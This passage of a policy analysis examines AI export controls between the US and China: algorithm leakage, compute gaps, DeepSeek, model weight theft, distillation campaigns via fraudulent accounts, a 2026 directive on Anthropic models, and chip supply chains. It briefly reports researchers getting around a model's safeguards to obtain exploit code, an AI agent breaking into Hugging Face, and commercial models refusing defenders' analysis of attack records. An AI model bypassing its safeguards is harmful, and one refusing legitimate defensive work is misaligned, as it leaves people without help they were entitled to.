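Chinese laboratories have learned most of these skills, and the DeepSeek data suggest that they learned many of them in China. But they cannot practice running computers as large as the biggest American ones, because they lack the chips. Chip controls may therefore protect this part of American know-how better than a rule restricting it could.

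It is hard to tell how much else the American laboratories are keeping to themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories among the field's biggest unknowns. As a rough check, the simple lag model implies that a tenfold gap in compute would by itself put China about ten months behind, while Epoch AI's measured average is seven. If American companies also had a large lead in secret methods, the lag should be longer than ten months, unless distillation and other copying make up the difference. Their secret methods therefore either give them a fairly small advantage or are leaking fairly fast.

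If algorithms and know-how are leaking, better security at the laboratories could be worth more than new export rules. Gan's scenario gives this some support, since reducing the flow of knowledge to the follower delayed it at least as much as slowing its own research did. But secrecy also holds back American laboratories, which learn from one another as well as from their own work. Measures that stop their engineers from talking to Chinese colleagues tend to stop them from talking to each other.

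### Whether a shortage of chips slows algorithms

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so chip controls might also slow a rival's progress on algorithms. To examine this, Barnett estimated how much compute the inventors of the 36 techniques had used. For the Transformer, the experiments took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the techniques needed hardly any training, because they do the same calculation faster and the inventors only had to measure the speed.

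Barnett then counted how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under a cap on computing power. They could have developed about half with no more than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that export controls on AI hardware are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough chips already.

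Barnett acknowledges that the estimate covers only the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique. It omits failed attempts and most later work to check that the technique still works in bigger models. It also omits the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason. The estimate therefore understates how much computing power research takes. But researchers with few chips would have used them more carefully, so a cap might have blocked fewer techniques than the count suggests.

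Inventing a technique also takes more and more computing power. Among techniques that needed real training runs, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, Barnett expects the typical technique of 2028 to need around 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2024, so a leading Chinese laboratory could still run such an experiment. But it could run fewer at once than an American competitor, which matters because most experiments fail.

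A count of techniques also gives a small refinement the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the size of the gains. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the improvements in a small modern model with older methods and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the Transformer, reduced the compute needed at that size by less than a factor of ten.

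Most of the remaining gain appears only in larger models, because the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly what a notable model of 2023 used, though far less than the largest. At that size they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, including 352-fold from the switch to the Transformer. For a tiny training run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold.

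A developer with little compute therefore gets less out of the same published methods. It may also fail to recognise the best ones, since a method that works well at a large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, which is nearly the opposite of Barnett's conclusion. However, they extrapolate a long way from their experiments. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many, and they did not test any innovations from after 2023.

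The two sets of findings are more compatible than the two conclusions. Google's researchers invented the Transformer on eight chips much weaker than H100s, well within Barnett's cap, but the design saves the most compute in enormous training runs. A chip shortage therefore does little to prevent a rival from inventing or copying a method, but does more to limit how much the rival benefits from it.

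A 20-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.3-fold a year, far below the threefold growth in the earlier illustration. At that rate, with the same tenfold gap in compute, the rival's lag would be nearly 15 months instead of ten. But a 10<sup>16</sup>-operation run is much too small to represent a Chinese laboratory. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate gives a lag of 11 months, close to the original estimate.

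Chips could become a tighter limit on research as AI systems do more of it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI researchers may not speed up progress much without enough compute for their experiments. A country short of chips could then run fewer AI researchers and test fewer of their ideas.

### Cheaper training and the case of DeepSeek

Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the price of any given capability (the access effect). Training a program to recognise pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

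In an invented example, three developers spend a fixed $900 million, $100 million and $10 million on their best model. A certain capability costs $900 million at the start, and the price of every capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The smaller developers can eventually afford that capability, but the largest moves ahead because the same $900 million now buys a more advanced one, which is the performance effect.

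| Year | Cost of the capability | Developers who can afford it | What the largest developer's model would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | Largest only | $900 million |
| 1 | $300 million | Largest only | $2.7 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | Largest and middle | $8.1 billion |
| 3 | $33 million | Largest and middle | $24 billion |
| 4 | $11 million | Largest and middle | $73 billion |
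| 5 | $3.7 million | All three | $219 billion |

The middle developer gets the capability after two years, but by then the largest developer has a model that would have cost nine times as much at the original prices. An export control that raised the middle developer's costs by 60% would delay it by another five months. The same increase added only two months in the earlier lag model, because the rival in that model was also spending more every year.

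A lead of this kind is worth less if extra performance stops mattering. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Some researchers argue that small developers will catch up in general, because each increase in compute improves a model by less than the one before. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues call this the argument that "meek models" will inherit the earth, and show that its conclusion depends on how one measures performance (*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026).

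In one approximation, a model's error rate is proportional to C<sup>−α</sup>, where C is effective training compute. Halving the errors takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes α about 0.154. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore makes 10<sup>0.154</sup> = 1.43 times as many errors. When the leader fails on 10% of tasks, the follower fails on 14.3%. Later, when the leader fails on 1%, the follower fails on 1.4%. The gap shrinks from more than four percentage points to less than half a point, but the follower still makes 43% more errors.

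Fogelson and colleagues prove that the scores of the leader and its followers eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, even if only the leader keeps increasing its spending. Scores without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, need not converge. An army or a hacker needs to be ahead of the opponent, so even a small difference in scores can matter. Diminishing returns are therefore a better argument against controls that aim at commercial advantage than against those that aim at security.

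DeepSeek became the most famous case of a smaller developer catching up. It reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on its H800s, which would cost $5.6 million if the chips were rented at $2 an hour. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on the stronger H100 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 equalled or beat on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning V3 into R1 cost only another $294,000.

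Much of the saving came from V3's design. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. DeepSeek's engineers also set aside part of every chip to manage traffic between chips, which helped them cope with the H800's slow links.

The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many times the number used in the final run.

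V3 was also closer to the existing efficiency trend than the comparison with Llama suggests. Its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier, is 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 6.4 times as many. If efficiency triples every year, it improves by a factor of 6.8 in 21 months, enough to account for that difference. Since V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, DeepSeek was probably ahead of the trend, but not by a factor of ten. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what one should expect from falling costs.

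The controls were also still fairly loose. Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s, whose arithmetic was as fast as the H100's, to China until October 2023, so V3 shows what good engineers could do with those chips under the first version of the rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed two to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. DeepSeek narrowed that gap with V3, then published its methods in detail, which let American companies apply them to far more chips.

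## Restricting trained models

A trained model holds the results of data, algorithms and compute in a single file, so a leak of that file bypasses the controls on all three. Even a very large model can fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it among the largest models whose size is public. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes.

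A rival can benefit from a model in three ways. With the weights, the rival can run the model on its own computers, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor nor stop this. The rival can also use the model over a network while it runs on the developer's computers. This requires no advanced chips of its own, but the developer can end it by closing the account. Finally, the rival can train its own model on the answers it receives, which is called distillation, and permanently keep part of the original model's ability.

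### Guarding the weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*), so no company ever had to obtain a license under 4E091. According to Morrison Foerster, the entry was formally removed on 19 November 2026.

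The exemption for open weights is consistent with American export rules, which generally don't cover published technology. Requiring a license would also be pointless for a file that anyone can download. For the same reason, the rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. A strong open-weight Chinese model could therefore have led to comparable closed American models being exempted.

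The threshold would have become outdated quickly. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in January 2025 would have taken about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> by the time BIS removed the entry, well below the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

A licensing rule also restricts the wrong party, because the developer of a leading model already has no wish to give its main asset to a competitor, and a thief would ignore the rule. The control would mostly have affected where American companies could store weights abroad and how well they had to protect them there.

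Model weights are hard to protect from theft because every group of chips used to serve customers needs a copy. In a 2024 study, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They recommended keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access, screening employees, and strictly limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. They thought stopping the most capable governments would take years and require help from the state's own security agencies.

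In the simple lag model, a rival ten months behind gains at most ten months by stealing one model, because it would have reached that level ten months later anyway. It still needs chips to run the model for many users, and its own next model will be behind again. But a spy with lasting access could copy every new model and so remove the lag.

### The June 2026 directive

Most people use leading American models over a network. The US government first treated this as an export on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

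On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement included Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

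A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the directive. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws in the company's own tests. If so, the directive did not keep this ability from China. However, Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the report, and officials may have feared that a wider bypass would follow. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government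 in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a license any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

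#### Telling foreigners from Americans

Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check people's nationality while they were using the service. An internet company may know a customer's payment card and approximate location, but neither shows citizenship. A check based on location would misclassify both a French engineer in Boston and an American in Paris. A company could check passports for a few hundred corporate customers, but Fable 5 was a product for hundreds of millions of people, many of whom reached it through an employer's account or another company's software.

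Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent?* points out that the rules assume one party transfers a particular item to another, whereas anyone can use an online model at any time. It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a user never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules and decided that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The letter applied to every foreigner, although the rule it cited is about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

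The government's best reply is that distillation turns access into a transfer, because a user who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy of it. Anthropic's warnings about Chinese laboratories support this argument. But the deemed-export rule exempts the finished programs that customers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were murky. A small legal-technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the requirement a week later.

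#### What it cost allies

Anthropic already refused to serve users in China and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the directive added few restrictions on Chinese customers. But it cut off British banks and Japanese manufacturers that had used the model lawfully. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, argues that the order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend against them.

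The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this risk with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the power to deny access to it. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was a US ally.

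Competitors took advantage of the shutdown at once. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised "borderless access", and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats these releases as responses to the directive. The marketing probably was a response, and the directive gave Z.ai a better sales argument, but Z.ai would have had the model anyway, because training one of that size takes much longer than a day.

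Washington has since relied more on informal pressure. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Vetting customers before a release avoids a sudden shutdown but still leaves foreign customers unsure whether they will get the next model, and on what terms.

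### What a student model can learn

CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, explains that a developer who distills a strong "teacher" model into a "student" can target particular skills, such as programming, by choosing which questions to ask the teacher. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. Most distillation is legitimate, since developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

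How much the student gains depends on what the answers contain and how good the student already is. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The students picked up ChatGPT's confident style, which impressed human judges, but closed little of the gap with it on tasks the examples did not cover. Answers that include the teacher's full reasoning are far more useful. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. It solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned only by trial and error.

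A student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, design or training method, so its developer learns little about how to build the next teacher. The developer also needs a capable model to start from, and training one takes the usual text and chips. The student learns only what its developer thought to ask the teacher about. American companies limit the gain further by hiding most of their models' reasoning and showing customers a summary.

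### The allegations against Chinese developers

In a memo to American lawmakers on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

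The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic counted them in February | What the US agencies alleged in September |
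|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used American models' outputs to train V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Improved the reasoning and programming of its M2 model |
| Alibaba | No figure | Improved its models' programming and customer-service dialogue |
| StepFun | No figure | Improved the programming and agent functions of Step 4 |
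| Z.ai | No figure | Distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data |

By late October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier charge from OpenAI when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025. They said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government responded to the September charges by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States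 tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where illicit distillation ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic complains that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on users in China. These are mainly breaches of contract, and an American company can hardly enforce its contracts in a Chinese court. American copyright law offers little help because it generally does not protect machine-written text with no human author.

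### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The US agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic makes the milder claim that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part". Neither measures how much distillation contributes, as EconoTimes notes. Both have an interest in a high estimate, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the agencies want American firms to tighten their defenses.

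The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models that year, which could explain some of the list, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September, after the period the advisory gives for the campaign.

The charge about Kimi K3 is more plausible, but Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days (three in June and 15 in July) when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train. The last stages can still improve a model's programming a great deal.

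The reported volumes also suggest that the exchanges supplemented ordinary training. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than a thousand times as much text. But the volumes look large compared with the data used in later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of Anthropic's total, would equal a quarter of the 600,000 worked solutions that DeepSeek selected to train R1.

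The average lag that Epoch AI measured is about three months shorter than a tenfold gap in compute would imply. If distillation explained the whole difference, it would help Chinese developers about as much as doubling their compute.

Anthropic is only partly right to argue that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips and so strengthens the case for chip controls. Anthropic's own chips generate the answers that the student model learns from, and training a model like V3 on 32 billion tokens would take about 0.2% of the compute used for V3's main training run. Chip controls do more to limit the training of the base model that the student starts from, and the long trial-and-error training that often follows distillation.

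### What has been done about it

Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 compressed a year of unresolved policy debate in Washington into a single news cycle. Yet according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October the government had not put any of the accused developers on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Listing the developers would make it harder for them to buy American goods and services, but it would not remove anything their models have already learned.

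Companies have therefore had to defend their models themselves. Anthropic changed its service in October to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could spoil the data a distiller uses for training, but a developer who suspects the wrong customer would be selling that customer bad answers. Defenses also have to keep working, because a rival can keep and copy any answers it has already collected.

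### Open weights and who is delayed by withholding

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies spread to computers around the world, and neither the developer nor any later American or Chinese rule can recall them. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. After announcing GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI took 264 days to release the largest version, while Moonshot took 11 days to publish Kimi K3's weights.

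A download is not always usable, however. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, which rules out most small organisations.

Commey asks whom a laboratory delays if it has built a dangerous model, useful for both attack and defense, and keeps it closed. Three groups might want the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign governments, can steal the weights, distill the model or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. The defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software. The laboratory can keep the model closed, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none.

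If the model stays closed, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is

P = e<sup>−λt</sup>

In the illustrative baseline, the yearly rate of finding a substitute for the model (λ) is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so publishing the model would help a larger share of the defenders. Whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, keeping the model closed gives the adversaries an advantage.

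This does not settle whether to publish, because publication also arms the opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes. A head start for defenders is a possible compromise. It works only if they put their protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before publication. For a head start of τ years and defenders who deploy at rate μ, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

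where λ<sub>S</sub> is the adversary's rate. With the baseline μ of 2.5, which means about five months to deploy, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and the adversary three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and no longer head start would do noticeably better.

Commey then assigns values to the benefits of access, the harm from attacks and the permanent loss of control over published weights. With the baseline values, a head start scores best, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards, and keeping the model closed comes third. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards is best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%.

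Commey chose the ranges for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Keeping the model closed was best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. The results also depend heavily on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do. Keeping the model closed was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the least such harm, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Commey also assumes that open access brings larger general benefits, such as privacy and competition, which favors publishing with safeguards.

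Restrictions on models can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers.

Commey's model fits export controls less well when the aim is to stay ahead of a rival. It treats a substitute as either adequate or not, and an AI model several months behind the best may be adequate for finding flaws in old software. A government that wants its AI to remain stronger than China's cares about those months, but Commey's calculation gives them no value once the substitute is adequate.

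## Restricting computing power: where chips are made and how fast they can be replaced

Unlike a copy of a model's weights, every AI chip has to be made in a factory, and nearly all the companies that can make the best ones are in the United States or friendly countries. This makes two of the five premises much stronger for compute than for data or algorithms, namely that the restricting side controls the supply and that the rival cannot replace it in time.

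Chip designers start with software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens dominate the market for this software. A factory then builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer, and other machines, mostly American and Japanese, deposit and etch the materials. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Nvidia doesn't own a chip factory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes its processors.

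The processor also needs data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies that data from stacks of thin memory chips joined by vertical wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a densely wired base.

### Measuring the chokepoints

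Economists measure how few suppliers a market has with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

ten suppliers with 10% each: 10 × 10² = 1,000

one supplier with everything: 100² = 10,000

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, for most steps in the AI supply chain as of July 2026. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

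| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | About a dozen companies | 19% for the largest | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% together | 1,410 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | 74% together | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | About 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
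| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 |

Two other steps are also highly concentrated, though they have no concentration index. Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors, and Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips.

The index is a good guide to monopoly, but an export control needs every capable supplier to comply. Three companies supply HBM, and two governments can stop all of them. ASML's monopoly would be useless to Washington if the Dutch government let ASML sell to anyone. The figure for model use comes from one service, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to different models. Chinese models handled about 66% of the activity there in July 2026, so the United States has no chokepoint over finished models.

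China's controls on gallium also rest on a chokepoint, since China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, which gives an HHI of 9,804. Akimitsu points out that a price rise in such a material hardly matters, because it raises a product's cost only in proportion to the material's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a device, doubling its price would add 0.1%. But without any gallium, a factory could not make the device at all. Other countries could refine gallium as a by-product of common aluminum ores, but they would have to build the plants first.

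### What the United States needs from its allies

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of how states use such positions, which they call "weaponized interdependence". Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can cut a rival off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

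The United States has less direct power over chips, because the most concentrated steps in making them are in other countries. It has some leverage over ASML's EUV machines, because they contain light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego and so the foreign direct product rule can apply to them. Since 2019, the Dutch government has also refused to license EUV sales to China. For older machines and for memory, the United States depends more on its partners, which have often been slow to act.

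Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how this works. When the United States tightens its rules on chipmaking machines, it usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies and expects their governments to pass matching rules. Those rules often came six months later or never. Chinese factories used the time to order years' worth of equipment, and many Japanese suppliers were earning well over 40% of their revenue in China. Neither country had matching controls on re-exports either. ASML could still sell China an older type of lithography machine that is good enough for 7-nanometer chips, the class that Huawei uses for AI. ("7-nanometer" is a trade name for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones.)

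South Korea's part was just as important. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China seven million stacks of HBM between those dates. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, used eight stacks, so the shipments were enough in theory for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025. The month's notice therefore delayed the control's effect by about a year.

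### Why chips are easier to control than files

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI, for four reasons. Large data centers are easy to detect because they occupy a lot of land and draw as much power as a town. Chips can be withheld because a chip that one buyer has is unavailable to another. Officials can count chips and add up their performance, but they have no comparable way to measure a country's algorithms. Finally, the chip supply chain is concentrated among a few suppliers.

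Chips also lose their value over time, so controls on them can still work after past mistakes. Chips break down under heavy use, and newer ones soon outclass those that survive. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's AI compute and then gets no more chips, while the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales. Its share falls to 4% after one year, 1.6% after two and 0.6% after three. A leaked dataset or set of weights also becomes dated, but its owner can keep using it without a new supplier. This advantage of controlling chips lasts only if China cannot make enough of them itself, and it has put enormous effort into doing so since about 2020.

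### Processors without EUV machines

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's processors with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV's wavelength is 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so it prints coarser lines. SMIC compensates by splitting one fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn, a method called multi-patterning. The method works, but every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

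TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's newest process in a Huawei phone processor. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) then examined a teardown of the same chip to see how far this method had advanced. It found that SMIC packed transistors as densely as TSMC's N6 process, which is several generations old, but at a higher cost and with less control over quality. The chip also used far more power than its rivals. One of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more work on whole-number calculations with 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core did with 4.5 watts. That gap reflects Huawei's designs as well as SMIC's manufacturing.

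The extra steps also slow production. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is also lower. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts its reported yield at under 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC.

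Yield depends heavily on size, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random with density D, the share of chips of area A that have none is

yield = e<sup>−DA</sup>

Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, the yield would be 35% for a 400-square-millimeter piece of silicon, which is about the size of each of the two processor pieces in Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950. It would be only 18% for a 665-square-millimeter piece, the size used in the 910C. A standard wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller pieces or 80 of the larger ones, so it would produce 50 working pieces of the smaller size or 14 of the larger. By shrinking the pieces, Huawei got more than twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip contains less silicon.

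Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can make differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts the whole country below 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports a figure of 30,000 to 50,000 from the bank UBS, which includes much older types of chip. A second company, Hua Hong, may add several thousand 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

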